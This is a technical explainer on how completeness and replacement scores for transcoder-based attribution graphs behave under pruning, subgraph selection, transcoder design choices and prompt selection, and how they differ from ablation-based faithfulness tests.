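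The replacement score suits claims about a whole chain, such as the claim that the model got from "Dallas" to "Austin" by way of Texas. A completeness score of 0.80 is weak support for such a claim, because the replacement score could still be anywhere from zero to 0.80.

Comparisons between transcoders need both scores, because together they show whether a change came from fewer errors per step or from shorter paths. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies the scores to graphs of conversations, using features from sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations instead of imitating its MLPs. In a test on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, both scores rose with conversation length. One explanation the paper suggests is that token embeddings account for a smaller share of the total influence in long conversations. If walks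 pass through more features before they reach a token, completeness would rise, but this can't explain the rise in replacement, which requires fewer walks to end at error nodes.

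## How is a pruned graph or a hand-picked circuit scored?

The scores in the previous sections mostly describe full attribution graphs, before anyone has removed nodes to make them readable. A full-graph score measures how well the transcoder works on a prompt, which is why Zhuo and colleagues average such scores over many prompts to compare transcoders. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* also uses unpruned graphs. Readers of a published figure usually want to know how much of the answer its few boxes account for. A full-graph score doesn't measure this, because the figure leaves out nearly all of the graph.

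A full graph can also get a high score just by being very large. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the MLPs' own neurons instead of transcoder features. When every neuron is included, the neurons together reproduce the MLP output exactly, so the replacement score is 1.0, but the graph is too large for anyone to read.

### From the full graph to the figure

Three versions of a graph can exist for the same prompt:

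- The full graph contains every node and edge that the program traced.
- The pruned graph contains the nodes and edges that a program keeps because they have the most influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues report that it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.
- The subgraph contains the nodes that a person selects from the pruned graph. In the interface of *circuit-tracer*, Hanna and colleagues let users pin the nodes they consider important and group similar ones into a "supernode", such as the "Texas" box in the Dallas diagrams.

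The same formulas work for all three versions, but a score means little unless the reader knows which version it describes.

### How pruning works

The program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, then keeps nodes from the top of the list until they account for 80% of the total influence. In the worked graph from earlier, the influences are 0.60 for f2, 0.50 for f1, 0.32 for e2, 0.30 for e1, 0.18 for r2 and 0.10 each for r1 and r3. The total is 2.10, and 80% of that is 1.68. The top four nodes add up to 1.72, so the program keeps both features and both tokens and removes all three error nodes.

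The pruned graph now looks as if the features explained everything, although the error nodes have a combined influence of 0.38. Pruning can remove error nodes like these because their influence is spread over many nodes that each rank low. A pruned graph with few error nodes is therefore weak evidence that the errors are small. *DifFRACT* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping every error node when it applies circuit tracing to a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators.

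The same effect matters when researchers use pruned graphs as data. *CodeCircuit* (2026) tries to infer from attribution graphs whether code written by a language model is correct. It prunes each graph at the 80% threshold and adds up the influence of the remaining error nodes, which would be zero in the worked graph.

The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published differs slightly from the procedure above, because it keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below 80%. In the worked graph, it would stop before e1 and lose the word "Dallas". It would also remove the logit, because the logit has no influence on itself. A working program therefore has to exempt the logit and should also exempt the prompt's tokens. Keeping or removing the node at the boundary matters much less in a graph with thousands of nodes.

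The second step removes edges. The score of an edge from u to v is

A(v,u) × B(t,v)

which is the share of v's input that comes from u, multiplied by v's influence on the logit. For edges into a logit, the logit's probability takes the place of B(t,v). If there is only one logit, with a weight of one, the edge score is the probability that a backward walk takes that edge. The program keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total. It recalculates the shares after removing the nodes, so the 98% refers to the influence among the nodes that remain. All seven remaining edges of the worked graph survive this step, because even the weakest has almost 5% of the total score. Real graphs have a long tail of much weaker edges.

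With these thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, depending on the length of the prompt. If the remaining nodes were as densely connected as the rest, removing nine out of ten nodes would by itself reduce the edges by a factor of about 100, and the second step would account for the remaining factor of five. *DifFRACT* uses the same 98% rule for edges but shrinks its graphs much less, by a factor of about 2.4 for nodes and 10 for edges. It reports that pruning increases its measure of attribution error by about four percentage points.

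Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read, and they call the values arbitrary. The command-line version of *circuit-tracer* uses the same values by default, according to its documentation by Hanna and colleagues, but the example in their paper sets the edge threshold to 0.95. The same software can therefore produce different pruned graphs of the same prompt.

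To show what the node threshold does, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four different settings:

| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Pruning the first nodes lowers completeness only slightly. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12. Per node, the last step reduces completeness about ten times as much as the first. More generally, Ameisen and colleagues find they can remove about nine out of ten nodes while reducing completeness by only 20%.

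The pruning threshold is different from the graph's scores. At a threshold of 0.8, the remaining nodes have 80% of the summed influence, but completeness is 0.70. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds correspond only very roughly to the percentage of influence that pruning preserves. One reason is that the influences of different nodes overlap.

The table has no replacement scores, but the equation from the previous section gives rough estimates of them. A completeness score of 0.70 corresponds to a replacement score of 0.40 if the average backward walk has two edges, and to 0.55 if it has 1.5. The default graph might therefore trace only about half of the influence on the output back to the prompt.

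### Removed nodes count as errors

Any score for a pruned graph needs a rule for the influence that used to run through the removed nodes. Ameisen and colleagues count it as error. Suppose someone removes f1, the Texas feature, from the worked graph. It supplied 50% of f2's input and 20% of the logit's. Both amounts now count as unexplained, so errors supply 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 of f2's input and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the logit's. The only unbroken paths left are those from e2, directly or through f2:

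R = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22

C = (1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.82 / 1.6 ≈ 0.51

The full graph scored 0.62 and 0.82. A backward walk that reaches f1 now stops there and counts as ending in an error. Removing nodes can only make walks shorter and more likely to end in an error, so neither score can rise under this rule.

Removing a single feature lowers the replacement score by the feature's influence multiplied by the share of its input that traces back to the prompt. The drop is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for f1 and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for f2. Removing f1 therefore lowers the score more, even though f2 has more influence and ranks higher when the program prunes. Ranking by influence is a sensible shortcut, but it doesn't always find the smallest graph with a given replacement score.

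A program could instead drop the removed nodes and rescale the remaining inputs so that they sum to one again. This is an easy mistake to make, because the normalization function in the published pseudocode rescales the inputs of any graph it receives. Without f1, the logit's inputs would become 75% f2, 12.5% e2 and 12.5% r3, and those of f2 would become 40% e2 and 60% r2. The replacement score would be

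R = 0.125 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.425

which is almost twice the correct value. Removing f2 instead of f1 gives an even stranger result:

| Graph | Completeness, removed node as error | Replacement, removed node as error | Replacement, inputs rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Without f1 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.425 |
| Without f2 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

With rescaling, the graph without its most influential feature scores higher than the full graph. Removing only the error nodes and rescaling the rest would give a replacement score of 1, regardless of the transcoder's quality.

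In their joint study of open models, Lindsey and colleagues also count removed features as errors, but they add each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. Contributions with opposite signs can then cancel. Suppose r2 is at the same layer and position as f1. Its edge of −3 into f2 and f1's edge of +5 combine into an edge of +2, the same size as the edge from e2. Errors now supply half of f2's input instead of 80%, and the replacement score is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.40 instead of 0.22.

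This version is well justified because the combined node holds everything in that MLP's output that the graph leaves out, and its effect on f2 is +2. But the two versions give very different scores for the same pruned graph. With cancellation, removing a feature can raise the score.

### Fewer features in training, or more pruning?

Researchers can get a small graph by pruning a larger one or by training the transcoder to use fewer features on each token. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2. They used CLTs with the same architecture but different values of L0, the average number of features active per token. They pruned the resulting graphs at several thresholds and compared replacement scores at the same final level of sparsity.

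The best graphs came from combining sparse training with some pruning. A transcoder sparse enough to need no pruning gave lower replacement scores than a denser one with some pruning, but pruning very heavily was also worse. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that L0 in training should be about 5 to 10 times the number of features per token wanted in the final graph. For a graph with about 20 features per token, that means training a transcoder with an L0 of 100 to 200.

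A likely reason is that training and pruning select features by different criteria. Training limits the number of active features on all kinds of text, with no information about which ones will matter for a particular answer. Pruning happens after the graph exists, so it can keep the features that influenced "Austin" and drop those that were active but had little effect on the output.

The factor of 5 to 10 is an estimate from one small model, but it suggests that the transcoder with the best full-graph score at a low L0 may not produce the best graph of the size people read.

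### Scores for a selected subgraph

Neuronpedia calculates both scores for the subgraph a user has pinned. As with pruned graphs, features outside the selection count as unexplained.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use these scores to evaluate subgraphs that a program selected. Reading a graph by hand takes an experienced person about two hours per prompt, so they try to automate the grouping of features. A language model writes a few short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The program measures how each feature responds to these probe prompts, then uses fixed rules to assign the feature a role and a name. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The program leaves out features that respond too inconsistently to get a stable name.

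For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, they started with 1,182 features, which they had already selected by influence. The program placed 458 of them in eight supernodes, including "Texas", "capital" and "Say (Austin)". For comparison, Birardi and Paulo give the scores of a subgraph that people had annotated by hand for the same prompt:

| Subgraph | Features | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
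|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Annotated by hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The automatic subgraph scores higher, but it has almost 22 times as many features as the hand-picked one. On average, each hand-picked feature contributes far more to the scores, as one would expect if people choose the most important features first. A fair comparison would need subgraphs of the same size, or a curve of scores against size like the one Ameisen and colleagues plot for pruning.

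A replacement score of 0.30 means that about 70% of the influence on the output either comes from error nodes or passes through features that the annotators did not select. Their readable diagram may still describe a real route from Dallas to Austin.

Both scores depend only on which features are in the subgraph, not on how the features are grouped or what the supernodes are named. Swapping the labels "Texas" and "capital", or dividing the 458 features into eight random groups, would leave the scores unchanged. Birardi and Paulo therefore test the groups separately by changing features in the model. In those tests, the automatic and hand-made groups performed about equally well despite their different scores.

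### Should a published circuit have a score?

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the small diagrams in their paper because these diagrams often leave out parts of the graph that are "boring" but necessary. On an addition prompt, for example, some features represent the fact that the text is a maths problem. The model may need them to produce a number at all, but they reveal little about how it adds 36 and 59. If a diagram omitted these features, a subgraph score would count them as errors, just as it would count a part of the calculation that the researchers had failed to find.

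This is a reasonable objection to ranking circuits by score, because a diagram that leaves out only the maths-problem features could score lower than one that leaves out the step that finds the last digit. Researchers who tried to maximize the score would also have to add features that readers don't need.

It is a weaker reason for publishing no score at all. Without one, a reader can't tell a diagram that covers 30% of the influence from one that covers 3%. The researchers also decide which features are boring after seeing the graph, and a feature that doesn't fit their explanation is easy to dismiss as background.

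One solution is to keep the boring features in the subgraph as a single supernode with a label such as "maths context". Grouping doesn't affect the scores, so these features would count as explained while adding only one box to the diagram. The missing influence would then come from transcoder errors and features the researchers had neither explained nor listed as background.

Researchers could also report the replacement score at each stage. If removed nodes count as errors and the shares stay as they were in the full graph, the differences between the scores show where influence was lost. In the worked graph, transcoder errors account for 0.38 of the influence and removing f1 accounts for another 0.40, which leaves 0.22. A better transcoder could reduce the loss from transcoder errors, and a larger diagram could reduce the loss from removing nodes.

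As a more systematic approach for future work, Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing a family of similar prompts and ignoring the features that are active on all of them. For addition prompts, this would remove the maths-problem features and keep those that respond to particular digits. But it would also remove any step that the model uses in every addition, even if that step is central to how the model adds.

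## What scores do trained transcoders reach, and what changes them?

Published averages put completeness at about 0.9 to 0.95 and replacement at about 0.58 to 0.8. They come from studies with different language models, prompts and numbers of active features:

| Study | Model | Prompts | L0 | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18L | 260 | 88 for the largest CLT | in a chart | in a chart |
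| Lindsey and colleagues | GPT-2 | 260 | varied | not reported | in a chart; 0.723 for one PLT variant |
| *CLT-Forge* | GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B | not stated | 10.0 and 22.5 | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 100 | 289 to 452 | 0.889 to 0.902 | 0.577 to 0.617 |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | Gemma | 30 | 10 to 100 | not reported | in a chart |

Ameisen and colleagues took their 260 prompts from the Pile, a public collection of text. The "telephone" prompt discussed earlier comes from a separate list they used while developing the method. *CLT-Forge* gives a single approximate pair of scores for both its models, as evidence that the library reproduces earlier results. It also shows a GPT-2 graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', with a replacement score of 0.77.

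### Cross-layer transcoders and more features

Ameisen and colleagues found that replacing PLTs with CLTs improved the scores most. Adding features also raised both scores considerably, but with diminishing returns. Their CLTs for 18L had between 300,000 and 10 million features. L0 stayed roughly the same as the CLTs grew, so the larger ones did not score higher by activating more features on each token. However, the larger CLTs also trained for longer, which may explain part of the improvement.

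A CLT has more parameters than a PLT with the same number of features, because each CLT feature needs several output vectors, an average of 6.5 in a 12-layer model such as GPT-2. To make the comparison fairer, Lindsey and colleagues gave their GPT-2 CLTs a quarter as many features per layer as their PLTs, about 33,000 instead of 131,000. The CLTs still generally had higher replacement scores at the same L0, although the PLTs were not dramatically worse. The same ranking held for Llama 3.2 1B.

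Zhuo and colleagues measured how quickly the returns from size diminish, but for reconstruction rather than the graph scores. They used the fraction of unexplained variance, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the real MLP output. Doubling the number of features in each layer lowered this fraction by about 11% of its value, and doubling L0 lowered it by about 9%. If the trend for features continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. This is a rough extrapolation because the trend covers only 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer.

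### More active features can raise the score

Replacement scores generally rise with L0, because a transcoder that can activate more features per token leaves less of the MLP output to the error nodes. But a graph with more active features is harder to read, so a higher score at a higher L0 isn't necessarily an improvement. Surprisingly, the transcoder with the worst reconstruction in Zhuo and colleagues' table of results has the second-best replacement score.

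They trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer open model, with 32,768 features per layer. The CLTs differ in how they choose which features are active:

- Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest features in every layer, for a total of 360 per token.
- Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest features across all the layers, so some layers get more than others.
- Cross-Layer BatchTopK also shares its budget among all the tokens in a training batch. Outside training there is no such batch, so each feature gets a fixed threshold instead. The estimated thresholds were too high, and only 289 features per token remained active.
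- JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, and a penalty during training pushes the total towards 360. The penalty weakens as the total approaches the target, and the total stopped falling at 452.

| Design | L0 | Unexplained variance | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
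| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |

JumpReLU reconstructs MLP outputs less accurately than Cross-Layer TopK in every layer, and 41% of its features had stopped activating by the end of training. Zhuo and colleagues attribute JumpReLU's high replacement score to its 452 active features, which give influence more paths that avoid error nodes.

This can happen even when the errors are larger, because the score formula counts features in full even when they partly cancel each other. An error node has only one edge into each target, so any cancellation within the error vector happens before the program takes the absolute value.

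Suppose an MLP contributes 8 units to the input of some later feature. One transcoder represents this as +6 from a feature and +2 from the error node, so the error's share is 2/8, or 25%. A second transcoder represents it as +9 from one feature, −4 from another and +3 from the error node. Its error is larger, but the absolute values now add up to 16, so the error's share is only about 19%. The second graph scores higher even though its reconstruction is worse and it has one more feature to interpret. Nobody has shown that this happened in the JumpReLU graphs, but extra features can raise the score this way without explaining more.

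The number of active features doesn't explain every difference in the table, though. Cross-Layer BatchTopK has 20% fewer active features than Per-Layer TopK and reconstructs the MLPs less well, yet their replacement scores are almost identical. This may be because they allocate features to layers differently. With Per-Layer TopK, unexplained variance is 5% to 12% in the first few layers but exceeds 40% in layers 15 to 19. The other three designs can shift features to the middle layers, which are harder to reconstruct, and all three do. Cross-Layer TopK keeps 12 to 14 features active in most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one on average in the last layer.

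Path length may also contribute. The equation from the earlier section gives an average backward walk of about 3.8 edges for Cross-Layer BatchTopK and 4.0 for Per-Layer TopK. Cross-Layer BatchTopK's shorter walks offset its higher rate of errors per step. Testing these explanations would require comparing all four designs at the same L0, and in particular a JumpReLU transcoder with 360 active features.

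JumpReLU's poor reconstruction may also be due to how Zhuo and colleagues trained it. Lindsey and colleagues used a different sparsity penalty and found that JumpReLU gave the best CLTs for GPT-2, although it needed more tuning than TopK.

### Raw neurons reach a score of 1.0

The extreme case of adding units is a graph built from all the MLP's own neurons, which scores 1.0 because it has no error nodes. For Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons in each of its 34 layers, such a graph could need almost 350,000 neuron nodes per token. The score doesn't reflect this size because it measures only how much is missing from the graph.

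Comparing neurons with transcoders is more useful when both have the same L0. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* matches L0 by keeping only the most active neurons and leaving the rest of the MLP output unexplained. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features, since different kinds of input tend to produce them. The test used 30 short passages from the Pile.

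At an L0 of 10 to 100, which the paper considers the practical range, transcoders from Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma models) had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. A good transcoder can therefore reach a given score with fewer units than the raw neurons need, but training a transcoder doesn't guarantee this.

This result is more favourable to neurons than the earlier comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, who found that both CLTs and PLTs clearly outperformed neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. The two studies use different measures and select neurons differently. Ameisen and colleagues applied a single activation threshold to all neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* keeps a fixed number in each layer, because typical activations in some models are about ten times larger in late layers than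 in early ones. A single threshold would keep too few neurons in the early layers of such a model or too many in the late ones.

### Better reconstruction without a better score

Researchers usually train transcoders to reduce reconstruction error, hoping that this will also raise the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two measures are closely related among transcoders of the same architecture. But the relationship differs between architectures, and skip connections are the clearest example.

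A skip connection adds a linear map S from the transcoder's input directly to its output:

ŷ = D z + S x + c

The sparsity penalty doesn't apply to S, so S can reproduce any linear part of the MLP's behavior without activating a feature. S also carries the output of earlier features forward through later layers. This gives a PLT feature some of the reach of a CLT feature with far fewer resources, so Lindsey and colleagues hoped S would provide some of the benefits of CLTs.

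PLTs with skip connections reconstructed GPT-2's MLPs better than ordinary PLTs at the same L0. But their replacement scores were generally no higher, and often lower, except when very few features were active. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers and amplify their effect. The input x contains both the earlier features and the earlier error vectors, and S transmits both. Everything that passes through S counts toward the reconstruction measure, but only the part that came from features or tokens counts toward the replacement score.

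For example, suppose an MLP contributes 10 units to a later feature, 6 from transcoder features and 4 from the error node. Adding a skip connection supplies 3 of those 4 units, which reduces the layer's own error to 1. But if 40% of what passes through the skip connection comes from earlier error nodes, those nodes contribute another 1.2 units. The total error therefore falls from 4 units to 2.2, rather than to 1. If the skip connection also enlarges the earlier errors, the improvement can disappear.

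Skip connections were more useful in two other cases. On Llama 3.2 1B, they improved the replacement scores of PLTs at a given L0, though not to the level of CLTs. They also helped a less resource-intensive CLT variant in which features from different layers share output vectors. With skip connections, this variant performed about as well on GPT-2 as an ordinary CLT with the same number of parameters.

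### A closer output without a better score

The replacement model can also become more like the original without any gain in the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues tried to improve both by fine-tuning a set of GPT-2 PLTs with skip connections, training them to bring the replacement model's output closer to the original's while keeping reconstruction error low.

They measured the difference between the outputs by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The results were:

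| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

With end-to-end training, the replacement model's output moved much closer to the original model's, but the replacement score fell slightly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the training may have put too little weight on reconstruction, or that another form of end-to-end training might work better. They did not pursue this further.

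The mismatch probably arises because the two measures come from different models. In the replacement model, errors from early layers distort the input to later transcoders, and fine-tuning can train the later ones to compensate. The replacement score comes from the local replacement model, where error nodes have already restored the correct input at every layer. There, the later transcoders have no distortion to compensate for, and their compensation could even appear as a new error.

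*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found a similar mismatch with neurons. A small set of neurons, with a trained linear map correcting their combined output, gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders did, even though their reconstruction error was much higher. The paper therefore groups the replacement score with reconstruction measures, despite its name, and uses "replacement" only for how well the model works with the substitutes in place.

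Training directly on the replacement score would avoid the need for a proxy. *CLT-Forge* reports that this gave unstable, noisy results. Even if it worked, this training could exploit weaknesses in the formula, for instance by adding features that cancel each other.

### How the choice of prompts affects the score

The averages describe a narrow selection of prompts. Zhuo and colleagues, who follow the approach of Ameisen and colleagues, keep a prompt only if it meets four conditions:

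- The model's most likely next token is the one that actually follows in the text.
- That token makes up less than one in 10,000 tokens of the training text.
- It does not appear earlier in the prompt.
- The model gives it a probability below about 82%. (The paper states this as a cross-entropy above 0.2.)

These conditions remove tokens that are easy to predict, such as common words and repetitions. Repeated tokens are a particular problem because attention can copy them from their earlier positions. The graph may then contain a short path from the earlier token to the output, which can give a high score even though the prompt hardly tests the transcoder. One prompt that Ameisen and colleagues kept describes an invention and ends with an optical fibre that "is optically", where the next word is "coupled". Another ends after "Good" in "Good luck".

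The filter also removes every prompt on which the model's top prediction is wrong. Researchers often want to explain such mistakes, but the averages provide little information about how well a graph would do so. It is unclear how much the filter changes the average.

The fewer prompts the scores are averaged over, the larger a difference must be to be worth interpreting. If the scores of individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.1, their average would have a standard error of 0.01 over 100 prompts and about 0.018 over 30. Differences between transcoders are usually more precise than these standard errors suggest when all are tested on the same prompts, because hard prompts lower every transcoder's score. Still, the difference of 0.001 between Cross-Layer BatchTopK and Per-Layer TopK is too small to rank them.

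#### Unusual text

A good average score is weak evidence that a transcoder will score well on text unlike its training data. Zhuo and colleagues drew their training text and test prompts from the same sources, so their scores apply to text similar to the training data.

The graph for the scrambled malware request from the first section is an extreme example. Its error nodes hid what had activated the refusal features.

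Ameisen and colleagues give no scores for this graph, but a simplified version shows what to expect. Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one refusal feature, which gets 90% of its input from a second. The other 10% in each case comes from error nodes. The second feature responds to the scrambled words, and gets 90% of its input from their error nodes and 10% from their tokens. The replacement score is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08, while completeness is about 0.66. The completeness score looks acceptable because two of the three steps are well explained, even though the graph shows almost nothing about why the model refused.

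#### The first token

Many models produce extremely large activations on the first token of a text. A transcoder can leave a large error vector there even if its relative error is small, and that vector may account for much of the influence in the graph. Studies handle this differently.

Lindsey and colleagues put an end-of-text token in front of every GPT-2 prompt and exclude it from the attribution. The unusual activations then occur on that token, so the first real word has more normal ones. Zhuo and colleagues discard any token whose activations are more than 20 times the average size, both in training the transcoders and in evaluating them. Almost all the discarded tokens are first tokens. Leaving such a token in the graph would test the transcoder on activations that were excluded from its training, which alone could lower the score.

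### What a fair comparison requires

The replacement score of about 0.8 from *CLT-Forge* looks much better than the 0.617 that Zhuo and colleagues report for Cross-Layer TopK. Yet the transcoders are almost equally accurate by the usual measure, with about 75% of the variance explained in the first case and 73% in the second. Before crediting the higher score to better transcoders, a reader would have to rule out differences in five other things:

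- Model: GPT-2 has 12 layers and Llama-3.2-1B has 16, while Qwen3-8B-Base has 36. A deeper model gives paths more layers in which to meet an error.
- Prompts: Zhuo and colleagues removed the easy ones. *CLT-Forge* does not describe its selection, and its one example is a simple question about opposites.
- L0: Zhuo and colleagues count active features across all the layers. *CLT-Forge* lists a mean of 10.0 for GPT-2 without specifying whether this is a total or an average per layer. If it is an average per layer, the total is 120.
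- Pruning: Zhuo and colleagues attribute over every active feature. *CLT-Forge* can both compute and prune graphs, and does not specify which version it scored.
- Code: *CLT-Forge* builds its graphs with *circuit-tracer*, which can include several output tokens, while Zhuo and colleagues use only the most likely one. Programs can also differ in how they treat the first token and which nodes they include in the completeness average.

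L0 is especially easy to misread because it can count the active features in one layer or in all of them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* lists an L0 of 47 for one of the Gemma Scope transcoders, but that covers a single layer of Gemma 3 4B. If the other 33 layers are similar, the total is about 1,600 features per token, more than four times the 360 that Cross-Layer TopK uses.

Matching L0 at a single value may not be enough either, because one design can be better with few active features and another with many. In the Gemma comparison, the Gemma Scope transcoders with the larger L0 were clearly ahead only when the graphs contained many features per token. Curves of replacement score against L0, like those of Lindsey and colleagues, show where such rankings change. The fairest of the single-value comparisons is between Per-Layer TopK and Cross-Layer TopK. Both had 360 active features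 and the same training settings, and Zhuo and colleagues scored them on the same 100 prompts. Their 0.04 difference in replacement score is therefore better evidence about transcoder design than the much larger gap between the two papers.

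## How do the scores differ from tests that remove parts of the model?

Before attribution graphs existed, researchers already used the words "faithfulness" and "completeness" for the results of ablation experiments, in which they disable part of a model and measure how well the rest performs a task. Work on attribution graphs uses the same words for different things:

| Term | In ablation research | In work on attribution graphs |
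|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How well the circuit performs with everything else ablated | Whether the graph describes the mechanisms the model uses, tested by perturbing both |
| Completeness | Whether anything outside the circuit also does the task, tested by ablating the circuit or parts of it | The average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes |

A completeness score of 0.80 for an attribution graph doesn't mean that the circuit keeps 80% of the model's performance when everything else is switched off.

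### The indirect object circuit

Much of the older vocabulary comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. For example, if a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and stops after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name, which averages 3.56 in the full model. They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

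To test the circuit, they ablated all the other attention heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. They used the average rather than zero because later parts of the model may rely on a typical nonzero value. This mean ablation removes the information about which name appears twice but preserves the information that the next word should be a name.

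Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. M∖K is the model with a set of components K ablated, and C∖K is the circuit without K. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone performs like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: the two still perform alike after losing the same components, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
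- Minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary parts, so for each component v there is some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance noticeably.

The circuit is faithful by this definition. Its logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's, so it kept 87% of the performance. It also passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness was harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps between circuit and model. But the circuit is not complete, because they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference, when they searched for the worst subsets by adding one component at a time.

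*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that, under these definitions, completeness includes faithfulness as a special case, because K can be the empty set. An unfaithful circuit is therefore incomplete, even if its only problem is an extra component that hurts performance. The paper also describes a model in which one component always outputs +1 and another always outputs −1. Removing either one ruins the result, so both pass the minimality test, yet removing both changes nothing. Cancelling components are also a problem for the graph scores, which count each of them in full.

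### A ratio with a baseline

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned faithfulness into a ratio. Let m be any measure of performance and ∅ the empty circuit, which is the model with every component ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ratio is 0 if the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. The completeness test applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit. The ideal result is 0, which would mean the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit.

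Suppose the full model scores 10, the fully ablated model 2, the circuit alone 8 and the rest of the model alone 5:

Circuit: (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75

Rest: (5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.375

The rest of the model recovers more than a third of the performance, so the circuit misses something. If the components' contributions added up, the rest would recover only the 0.25 that the circuit lacks. The extra 0.125 means that the two parts interact, for example because both can perform some of the same computations. The 87% for the IOI circuit was calculated without subtracting the baseline. Calculated that way, this circuit would score 8/10, or 80%.

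Marks and colleagues applied these tests to Pythia-70M, a small open model, as it chose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. Their circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features and error nodes, which hold what the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half of it.

They allowed circuits to include error nodes, so a circuit made mostly of error nodes could reach a faithfulness of 1 without explaining anything to a human reader, although its graph scores would be low. They also tested the circuits without error nodes to see how much the circuits depended on them. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the MLP and attention errors did less damage. The errors could not do the task alone, since ablating just a few features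 eliminated the model's performance even with every error node in place.

### Sufficiency, necessity and traced influence

Ablation tests and graph scores answer three separate questions:

- Sufficiency: how much performance remains if only the circuit is left? In the example with scores of 10, 2, 8 and 5, the answer is 75%.
- Necessity: how much performance disappears if only the circuit is removed? The score falls from 10 to 5, which is 62.5% of the distance to the baseline.
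- Traced influence: in a normal run, what share of the influence avoids error nodes? The replacement score answers this for whole paths and the completeness score for single steps.

You can't calculate a graph score from the four numbers in the example, because they describe what the model does after an intervention, whereas graph scores describe the connections in a run without one. The IOI circuit also has no error nodes, because it consists of attention heads and leaves every MLP unchanged. An attribution graph instead replaces the MLPs and freezes the attention patterns. A better transcoder for GPT-2 would probably raise the graph scores, but the IOI circuit's faithfulness would still be 87%.

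Graph scores don't determine ablation results either. The worked graph from earlier has a replacement score of 0.62 and a logit of 10. Suppose each feature's activation equals its input whenever that input is positive, and set all three error nodes to zero:

- f1 loses the +2 from r1, so its activation falls from 6 to 4.
- f2 now gets 3.33 from f1 and 2 from e2. It also loses the −3 from r2, so its activation rises from 4 to 5.33.
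- The logit gets 8 from f2, 1.33 from f1 and 1 from e2, for a total of 10.33.

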